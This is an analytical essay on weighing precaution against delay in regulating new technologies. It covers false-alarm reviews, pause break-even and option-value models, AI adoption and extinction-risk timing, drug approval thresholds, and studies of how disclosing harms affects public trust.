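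Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, made a more systematic search for the agency's second collection. They gathered 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions, then checked each against scientific reviews. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified:

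| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone loss, acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| No regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
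| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, a corn disease |

Only two of the four false alarms, those about saccharin and food irradiation, held back a technology. From 1977 the United States required a warning on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it causes bladder cancer in rats. The mechanism does not seem to apply to people. The FDA approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, from the late 1960s until the 1980s.

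In the other two cases, fear led officials to do more. The US agriculture department encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a destructive blight to return. In 1976 the government vaccinated about 40 million Americans against a swine flu that never spread. It stopped the vaccinations after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people.

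The review's definitions make false alarms hard to find. Scientists rarely declare a substance safe, however long they study it. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the analysis counted some risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions about exposure as measurements.

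Some of the review's verdicts are odd. It lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though few food safety agencies would call it one at normal doses. But it also lists mad cow disease as uncertain, although the human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain, so the errors do not all favour precaution.

A second objection is that the agency publishing the review was sympathetic to precaution. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes the project as showing how costly "misuse or neglect" of the precautionary principle can be. That is a reason to check the criteria carefully, but the agency did not prompt the original analysis, which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had already published in an academic journal as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox's objection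 is more serious because it would apply regardless of who paid for the work.

### False alarms the review left out

The review counts only government regulation, so it excludes many of the ways fear stops a technology. LYMErix would not qualify, because its manufacturer withdrew it when sales collapsed. Neither would Bendectin, a morning sickness drug whose American maker stopped selling it in 1983 after lawsuits blamed it for birth defects. Large studies found no such link, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name. Pregnant women had gone 30 years without an approved drug for morning sickness, partly because thalidomide had made such accusations so believable.

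The alarm over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine did more damage. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link with autism, based on 12 children. Large studies found no link, and *The Lancet* eventually retracted the paper. By then the share of English two-year-olds vaccinated had fallen from about 92% to 80%, and measles later returned. Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so Hansen and Tickner classed the case as an unregulated alarm.

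New media have raised alarms more regularly than any other technology. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben recalls a 1941 study in which more than half of the children examined were judged severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Parents and politicians later had similar worries about television, video games and social media. Orben describes a cycle in which politicians ask scientists whether a new medium harms children, the scientists start almost from scratch, and concern shifts to a newer medium before they have an answer.

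Radio crime dramas evidently did not ruin a generation, so this history is a good reason to doubt sweeping claims about new media, but it is weaker evidence that each medium was harmless. People stopped worrying about radio largely because television arrived, not because researchers had settled the question. Orben mainly criticizes slow and repetitive research, which can miss a real harm as easily as it can prolong a false alarm.

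### No single base rate

The share of past warnings that proved false, or the base rate, can serve as a starting estimate for a new warning. In the 88 cases, this share varies widely depending on what one counts. Confirmed false alarms make up 5% of all the cases, but 13% of the 32 that the review settled as either real risks or false alarms. If every uncertain case and every unregulated alarm also proved false, the share would be 53%.

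The sample consists of complaints about overreaction, not of warnings, so none of these figures gives the chance that a new warning is wrong. The sample does provide a rough test of the complaints. Among the settled cases, the risk was real seven times as often as it was not, so someone who dismisses a warning as "another false alarm" needs evidence about that particular technology. Cox's criticism casts doubt on the seven-to-one ratio, but the review still found few clear false alarms in a collection that critics of regulation had largely assembled.

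A better estimate would require a list of warnings recorded when they were made, including those since forgotten, and a follow-up decades later. Even then, an average might not be useful, because warnings about a sweetener and a nuclear reactor might have too little in common. A plausible mechanism does not reliably show that a warning is right. Molina and Rowland had one for their warning, which proved correct, but so did LYMErix's critics, whose claims studies did not support.

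The cases differ more clearly in how quickly people could discover a mistake. People knew after one winter that swine flu had not returned, but the harm from leaded petrol built up in people for decades without their knowing. Doctors can check within months whether an AI tool misses tumours, if they compare its results with later diagnoses. They would need much longer to learn whether relying on it had made them worse at reading scans themselves.

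## Weighing near-term harm against delayed benefit

A regulator who can't yet tell whether a warning is right still has to choose between allowing a technology and waiting. Waiting deprives people of the benefits they would have had if the technology had arrived sooner. But it may also prevent an injury and a backlash that would have delayed the technology for much longer.

### A break-even rule

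Suppose a technology would save *b* lives a year. If its makers launch it now, there is a probability *q*₀ that a backlash will keep it out of use for *T* years. If they first pause for *d* years to fix its faults, the probability falls to *q*₁. The expected delay is *q*₀*T* years without the pause and *d* + *q*₁*T* years with it. The pause therefore shortens the expected delay if

(*q*₀ − *q*₁)*T* > *d*.

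The pause may also prevent direct harm. Let *H* be the number of people a serious failure would kill, and suppose the pause lowers the probability of that failure from *p*₀ to *p*₁. If every death counts equally, the pause is worthwhile when

*b*[(*q*₀ − *q*₁)*T* − *d*] + (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*H* > 0.

Suppose a technology would save 10,000 lives a year, but a public backlash could delay it by ten years. A one-year pause that cuts the chance of a backlash from 30% to 15% avoids an expected 1.5 years of delay but adds one year of its own. The net gain is half a year, or 5,000 lives, before counting the direct harm.

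If the chance falls only to 25%, the pause avoids half a year of backlash but leads to a net loss of 5,000 lives, so to save lives overall it must also prevent more than 5,000 expected deaths from direct harm. If a failure would kill 50,000 people, cutting its probability from 20% to 5% would be enough, since that prevents 7,500 expected deaths. Cutting it to 15% would prevent only 2,500.

These numbers are invented. The example also assumes that the yearly benefit is constant, that a life saved in ten years counts as much as one saved now, and that a backlash delays the technology but never ends it.

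Even so, the rule has two useful consequences. A pause can't prevent more delay from backlash than was expected without it, so a pause longer than *q*₀*T* (three years in the example) can be worthwhile only if it prevents direct harm. The value of *b* does not affect whether a pause shortens the delay. If a product would save more lives, more people would die during a delay caused by backlash as well as during a pause, which weakens a company's argument that its product will save too many lives to wait.

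The result depends heavily on *T*. Gene therapy's slow years suggest a value of about six at most. If *T* is 6, even the pause that halves the chance of a backlash loses a tenth of a year, or 1,000 lives. If *T* is 24, the number of years Americans have gone without a Lyme vaccine, the same pause gains 2.6 years. If a backlash stops only one company while its competitors carry on, as Waymo did after Cruise's crash, *T* should shrink in proportion to the benefit that continues.

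The probabilities are no easier to estimate. Past warnings provide no single base rate for *p*₀, and nobody has measured how much a year of safety work reduces the chance of a backlash.

### Discounting and open-ended delays

Economists usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At 3% a year, the gain in the first example falls from 5,000 lives to about 3,500. It falls because the pause gives up the first year's benefits, which count almost in full, to avoid a backlash that would have removed benefits in later years, which count for less. Many philosophers object to valuing a life less merely because it is saved later, and on their view the gain remains 5,000 lives.

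Rare but very long backlashes can matter more than discounting. If nine in ten backlashes last five years and one in ten lasts a century, the average is 14.5 years, nearly three times the typical length. Permanent rejection would be even worse, unless another technology eventually supplied the same benefit.

Pauses can also last longer than planned. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a brief moratorium on AI could become a permanent ban. Suppose the one-year pause has a 5% chance of lasting 20 years. Its expected length is then 1.95 years, and instead of saving 5,000 lives, it is expected to cost 4,500. Bostrom also notes that a pause may come too early, which would make people less willing to pause again when it would help, or may move the work to less scrupulous developers.

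### Option value

A pause can also produce information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the chance to learn strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible decision. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument.

A government is considering a dam that would permanently flood a valley. The dam would produce electricity worth $10 million in the next few years and $100 million after that. If the valley stays dry, there is a 50% chance that one of its plants will yield a medicine worth $160 million, and otherwise the valley is worth nothing. Building now is worth $110 million and preserving the valley permanently is worth $80 million on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the dam.

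But suppose biologists can study the plants in the next few years. A government that waits loses $10 million of electricity, then keeps the valley if the plant is useful and builds the dam if it isn't. Waiting is worth $130 million on average, $20 million more than building now.

The information is worth $30 million, because a government that waited without learning anything would build the dam later and get $100 million. Fisher and Hanemann call this $30 million the quasi-option value, and point out that critics had confused it with the net advantage of waiting. Quasi-option value is never negative, but waiting can still be a net loss. If the early electricity were worth $40 million, for example, the government should build at once.

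Irreversibility is a reason for caution, but other considerations can outweigh it. OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay gains nothing if people can't learn more while they wait, and that sometimes both choices are irreversible. A hospital can switch off an AI scan reader in an afternoon, whereas a gene that has spread from a crop to wild plants is much harder to recall. But pausing the scan reader can also do irreversible harm if a patient dies of a tumour it would have found.

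Few researchers have measured option value in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value a forest's benefits to other countries.

### Learning from use

The biologists could study the valley without flooding it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger when only development provides the information. That may mean a few exploratory wells rather than a whole oil field.

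Economists who model AI disagree partly about how society learns about its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about them as time passes, however much AI it uses. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If the damage from misuse is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

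Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI. In his model, a regulator chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which it has been adopted, so full adoption would show for certain whether AI is harmful.

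Let *g* be the benefit of full adoption in one period, *m* the damage if AI is harmful (with *m* larger than *g*), *μ* the probability that it is harmful, and *δ* the weight on the second period. If the regulator can withdraw AI, adopting it fully is worth *g* − *μm* in the first period. In the second, the regulator keeps it only if it proved harmless, which is worth *δ*(1 − *μ*)*g*. The total is positive if

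*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*g* / (*m* + *δg*).

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and both periods count equally. A regulator who could not learn from use would adopt AI only if the probability of harm was below one third, but one who can learn should adopt it if the probability is below one half. At 40%, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2, but the second brings an expected gain of 0.6 because the regulator would continue only if AI had proved harmless.

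If nobody can withdraw AI once people depend on it, the best choice is often partial adoption. With the same numbers and a 30% probability of harm, a regulator who could not learn would adopt AI everywhere at once, while one who learns from use should start at about 58% of full adoption. At 35%, the first regulator would refuse it and the second should start at about 46%. (These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft, since the thresholds printed there contain algebraic slips.) Gans summarises the effect of learning on early adoption as follows, where an optimist is someone who would adopt AI without further information:

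| How regulators learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists do not change |

The hospital can learn about some harms before it uses the AI tool and about others only by using it. Engineers can test whether the tool misses tumours in old scans before any patient depends on it, which would justify a short pause. The hospital can't find out whether radiologists lose their skill until they work with the tool, so it could introduce the tool gradually and keep testing the radiologists. Gans likewise expects laboratory tests to work less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI, as students might.

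Wide use is probably less likely to reveal harm early than Gans's model assumes. Drivers burned leaded petrol on an enormous scale for decades before governments acted on the harm. The model also assumes that the regulator will withdraw AI if it is harmful and keep it otherwise. After an accident, however, the public may reject a technology that engineers could have repaired, so early adoption risks the backlash that a pause might prevent.

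In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a paper in the journal *Economic Policy*, argues that the case for such a pause depends on whether people can learn about the harms during it. Any proposal for a pause should therefore specify which tests developers would run in that time.

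### Economic growth and extinction

The break-even rule assumes that a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, but human extinction would also end all later benefits. Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI if it could bring both faster growth and extinction. According to Bostrom's summary of the result, the best length of time to run such an AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people.

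A simplified version shows how large the effect is. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society can switch it off at any time and keep the income it has gained. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times a year's income. Society chooses the stopping date that maximises the product of its chance of survival and its well-being at the final income.

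If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should run the AI for about 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, it should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Economists use both assumptions, and better data about AI would not settle which is right.

If AI also cures diseases, the tolerable risk is much higher, because longer life may not lose its value as quickly as extra income does. Bostrom's argument starts from this point. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it now would raise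 their life expectancy if the probability *x* that it killed everyone satisfied

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%. If AI extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, without discounting:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
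|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits in the table are longest when safety progress is slow or moderate. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, waiting often gains too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he generally favours developing it quickly and then pausing briefly before its full release.

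Small changes in the assumptions can overturn these results. A 3% discount rate raises the best wait from zero to 29 years when the initial risk is 50% and progress is 1% a year. The results also depend heavily on the figure of 1,400 years, and nobody knows whether AI could achieve it.

The calculation counts only people who are alive now, so it gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom says an overall judgement would have to include other factors, and notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be justified if they reduced the risk of extinction. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that the paper assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Their objections are strongest against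 the 97% figure, which would support a launch that was almost certain to kill everyone.

### Two kinds of error in drug approval

Drug regulators have much better data for weighing harm against benefit. They can err by approving a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or by rejecting one that does (a Type II error). The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial by luck. A stricter standard approves fewer ineffective drugs but, for a trial of the same size, rejects more effective ones.

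*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the significance threshold for clinical trials that would minimise expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, the threshold was 23.9–27.8%, about ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2–1.5%, which means the usual standard was too lenient for that disease.

The earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method. It scores each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using American data on deaths and disability. Harm from medical treatment scores 0.07. The worse the disease is compared with that harm, the more willing a regulator should be to risk approving a useless drug:

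| Disease | Severity | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one (0.71 against 0.07). Suppose companies test 100 drugs that work and 100 that don't. Trials with the usual threshold and a 90% chance of detecting a good drug would pass 2.5 useless drugs and reject ten good ones. If each useless drug passed counts as one unit of harm and each good drug rejected counts as ten, the total harm is 102.5. The recommended trials would pass about 28 useless drugs and reject about one good one, for a total of about 40. Each would also need fewer patients, 1,027 per group instead of 1,345.

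The calculation assumes that half of the drugs tested work. If only one in ten did, the 27.9% threshold would let through about 250 useless drugs for every 100 good ones, and the best threshold would be stricter. Looser standards might lower the share that work by encouraging companies to test weaker candidates. The method also leaves out trust. If doctors learned that most newly approved cancer drugs were useless, they might stop prescribing the good ones.

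Even so, the results are a strong argument against using one threshold for every disease. Officials have their own reason to be strict, because the deaths of patients waiting for a good drug are hard to see. FEE's opinion article *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine new results with earlier evidence. According to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first design approach the guidance proposes is still to fix the Type I error rate.

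### Unequal risks, consent and promised benefits

A net count of lives saved leaves out who is saved and who dies. In the first example, the one-year pause causes 10,000 deaths and saves an expected 15,000 lives later. Most of the 10,000 are already ill, while many of the 15,000 are healthy now or not yet born. A patient with a year to live therefore has good reason to oppose the pause, even if it helps patients overall. Bostrom finds the same conflict over AI, because old and sick people would do better with an early launch, while young and healthy people have less to lose by waiting.

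Consent also matters. Even if driverless cars reduce deaths overall, a pedestrian may reasonably object to a risk that only the passengers chose. Compensation can partly answer this objection. The United States, for example, taxes routine vaccines to pay people injured by them. But money cannot compensate people who die, and it does not give anyone a chance to refuse the risk.

The benefit may also never arrive. A company can usually describe its hopes for a product in more detail than its critics can describe the harm, and it profits if regulators accept a high estimate of the benefit. If a technology would save 1,000 lives a year instead of the promised 10,000, the pause that seemed likely to result in 5,000 deaths would result in only 500, and preventing a much smaller harm would justify it. Regulators should therefore reduce *b* to allow for the chance that the technology fails, or that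 people would get much of the benefit some other way.

A delay in research can also differ in length from the resulting delay in benefits. Bostrom notes that new medical treatments must pass long clinical trials and then take time to reach most patients. If an AI system designs a drug a year sooner but the drug waits a year for a place in a trial, patients gain nothing from the faster research. A pause in AI development causes deaths only to the extent that it delays treatments.

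### The precautionary principle and its rivals

The precautionary principle is meant to guide regulators when they have no reliable values for any of these quantities, which is often the case. Under its weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. Governments adopted a version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, limited to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people reject the weak form. It only requires regulators to treat an unproven danger as possible, and they can still weigh costs and benefits.

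Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, a regulator should block an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. Blocking a vaccine creates a risk of disease, and closing a reactor creates a risk of air pollution. People can apply the principle only by ignoring some of these risks, and they tend to ignore the ones that are familiar or hard to see.

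Because of this objection, the strong form can't be a complete guide to decisions, but it can still make sense to put the burden of proof on companies. A drug company knows its product best and can afford a trial, while patients can't test the drug themselves. Deciding how much proof to demand is difficult, but the thresholds for pancreatic and prostate cancer suggest that it should depend on how much harm people would suffer without the product.

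The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. It protects people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, who must also count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. Counting these benefits corrects a real omission in the precautionary principle, but the burden of proof can leave harmful technologies in use. If harm takes decades to appear, or only the company has the data, critics cannot prove their case in time, as happened with leaded petrol.

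Sunstein has since defended a narrower kind of precaution, arguing in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) that it often makes sense to give up some benefit now to avoid irreversible losses and stay flexible while new information arrives. This reasoning, based on option value, avoids the paralysis of the strong form because, under it, a sacrifice can be too large to justify. A government might delay releasing an organism that could spread beyond recall, but let a hospital try software that can be switched off.

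Policymakers can also prepare to recover from harm instead of trying to prevent all of it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) treats AI as a tool whose largest effects will take decades, and recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience against catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Resilience is a sensible response to harms that society can repair, such as fraud or a failed hospital system. It offers no protection against extinction, so how much policymakers should rely on it depends on how likely one thinks extinction is.

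## Whether disclosing harms raises or lowers trust

A company that fears a backlash can pause to fix its product, but it can also tell people about the faults before they find out themselves. If the hospital had warned patients which tumours its AI scan reader tends to miss, some would have refused the tool, and others might have wondered why the hospital was using it at all.

Disclosing a harm can affect people's acceptance of the product, their trust in the speaker, and their belief in conspiracies to hide the truth. One of these can rise while another falls, and a company that tracks only its sales will notice only changes in acceptance.

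### Open and vague messages about vaccines

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, measured all three. More than 13,000 people took part, half Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. They read an open description of a vaccine's good features, an open description of its drawbacks (such as being less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine), or vague reassurance (such as that it was "sufficiently effective").

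*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, reports that reading about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more than people who had read vague messages. The vague messages did not raise willingness either. They left it only slightly higher than messages about the drawbacks did, and they led to more belief in conspiracy theories. An authority with bad news therefore gains very little by being vague, and loses some trust.

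Lower acceptance is not always a failure. Worse side effects make a vaccine less desirable, and someone who declines the vaccine after reading an accurate description may have understood it well. But refusals can lead to deaths in a pandemic, so officials have a real reason to hesitate before publishing bad news.

A message can also include risks without sounding less trustworthy. In April 2021, researchers randomly assigned 2,928 British adults to read one of three messages about Covid vaccines, according to The Communication Initiative. They compared a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service's website with a balanced approach that gave both risks and benefits and admitted gaps in the evidence. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that balance did not make the message less trustworthy, and that people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted the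 balanced version slightly more. A second study, about nuclear power, had similar results.

However, trust gained this way may not lead to acceptance. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes an experiment with about 1,700 participants, in which researchers raised some participants' trust in science by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary). Those participants were no more willing to wash their hands or keep their distance from others, and were slightly less willing to get vaccinated.

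### Uncertainty and later bad news

People who disclose a harm often don't know how large it is, so they also have to decide how to express their uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how this choice affects trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

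Across the four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 44% of people who saw a range and about 29% of those who read the verbal statement trusted the number more than the average person who saw no caveat. Each share would be 50% if the caveats had no effect. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the verbal statement and by only 0.03 with the range.

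Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because readers learn that it is less exact than they assumed. The researchers also ran an experiment on the live *BBC News* website, where showing a range around the unemployment rate had no significant effect on 1,531 readers' trust in the figure or the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same for Covid statistics with 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023).

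These averages hide some disagreement. In earlier studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Admitting uncertainty may help only when the estimate turns out to be wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective, while the other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the speaker equally. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective. Trust fell in both groups, but by 0.34 standard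 deviations more among those who had heard the confident version.

The cautious speaker's range was also wrong, because it did not include 40%. Admitting uncertainty therefore seems to have protected trust in the speaker even though the estimate was mistaken. But the announcements also differed in what they said about government restrictions. The confident speaker promised that the vaccine would allow the government to lift them, while the cautious one said only that it might.

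In an experiment with 2,165 British residents, Stedtnitz and colleagues varied only the uncertainty in what they told people about a hypothetical vaccine. Adding a range to an estimate did not reduce willingness to take the vaccine. When later data put its effectiveness at the bottom of that range, people who had seen the range were more willing to take it than people who had seen a single figure. The result for side effects was similar but not quite statistically significant. The only negative effect came when the researchers explained why the safety estimate was uncertain, partly because side effects might emerge later. This explanation lowered perceived safety by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

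Speakers can also express too much uncertainty. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, replaced a statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one that a link could not be ruled out. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) tested both versions on nearly 3,000 Americans. Those who read the new one considered vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). This does not contradict the other experiments, because their ranges reflected the data, whereas the CDC's new wording suggested much more doubt than the research supports.

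### Admitting the use of AI

Disclosure did more damage to trust in experiments on AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss of trust among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

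The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that people whose AI use is exposed by others lose even more trust than those who disclose it themselves. But if disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 30 (an invented figure), a professor who cares only about trust should still stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 53%. A rule requiring everyone to disclose would remove this advantage, and might make disclosure seem less suspicious because it would no longer single anyone out.

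These results apply only loosely to the hospital, because a professor who admits using AI discloses a possible shortcut in work that students expected a person to do, whereas a hospital that lists the tumours its tool misses gives patients information that could protect them. The amount and form of disclosure may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of AI in news writing, found that some kinds of disclosure, but not all, can bring readers' wish for more transparency into conflict with their trust in the article.

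### Exaggeration in press releases

Scientists can also lose trust by promising too much. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, they counted three kinds of exaggeration:

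| Exaggeration beyond the paper | Press releases | News, if the press release exaggerated | News, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' announcements. The comparison doesn't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in news stories, because everyone may be inclined to overstate some findings. It also doesn't measure exaggeration in the papers themselves. Exaggerated press releases did not attract noticeably more coverage, so universities apparently gained little from them.

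*Claims of causality in health news* (Rachel Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine press offices. The researchers edited some so that the headline and main claims matched the strength of the evidence, for example by writing that a food "may" reduce a disease. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases with this change and 52% without it. The gap was small partly because press officers had begun writing more cautiously in every group. When the researchers grouped press releases by their wording instead of their assignment, the figures were 60% for those that matched the evidence and 32% for those that did not, but this comparison was not randomised. News outlets covered 55% of the press releases in both assigned groups, so the cautious wording did not reduce coverage.

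### Openness and warranted trust

Some philosophers doubt that openness always helps people trust the experts who deserve it. John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic obligation to be open, honest or transparent. Most people can't check a climate model, so they rely on scientific institutions to accept only well-supported claims. Many also have a false picture of how science works, so if they see scientists arguing, discarding data or deciding how to present a graph, they may mistake normal practice for fraud and stop trusting reliable research.

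Something like this happened in 2009, when someone hacked and published the emails of climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Critics presented phrases from the emails as proof of fraud, but several inquiries found no fraud. But the case also supports John's opponents. Muir Russell's inquiry criticised the scientists for not being open enough, and their reluctance to share information had made the emails look worse.

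Byron Hyde's *Lying increases trust in science* (2025) argues that openness about good news raises trust, but openness about bad news, such as a conflict of interest, lowers it. An institution that wanted only to maximise trust would therefore have a reason to lie. Hyde considers this a serious problem and proposes teaching people that science is fallible, so that ordinary failures no longer shock them.

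Petersen and colleagues found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks raised trust. This seems to contradict Hyde, but a conflict of interest reflects badly on the speaker rather than the product. A company may gain trust by admitting that its AI tool misses small tumours, but may rightly lose it by admitting that its managers ignored reports of the problem.

John's critics object to letting experts manage what the public knows. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, partly out of unsupported fears that patients would kill themselves. By 1979, 97% of doctors in a similar survey preferred to tell them. Experts can be as wrong about the public as the public is about them. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's case for allowing lies or concealment to preserve trust.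 Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, uses science journalism to argue that John's arguments are weak.

Another, practical objection to concealing harms is that secrets come out. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that limiting openness to protect trust often destroys it, because people suspect that someone is withholding information for their own good. Cruise's regulators reacted in much this way. An argument for concealment therefore has to account for the chance of discovery and the extra damage discovery would do. Whether scientists owe people the truth regardless of its effect on trust is a separate, moral question.

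### Warnings of AI catastrophe

AI companies are unusual in warning that their own technology could kill everyone. Critics say these warnings distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called for an end to "fearmongering narratives about existential risks".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits, or read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, the rating of how much present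 harms would matter fell by 0.42 points out of ten, a borderline result after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third, it rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11.

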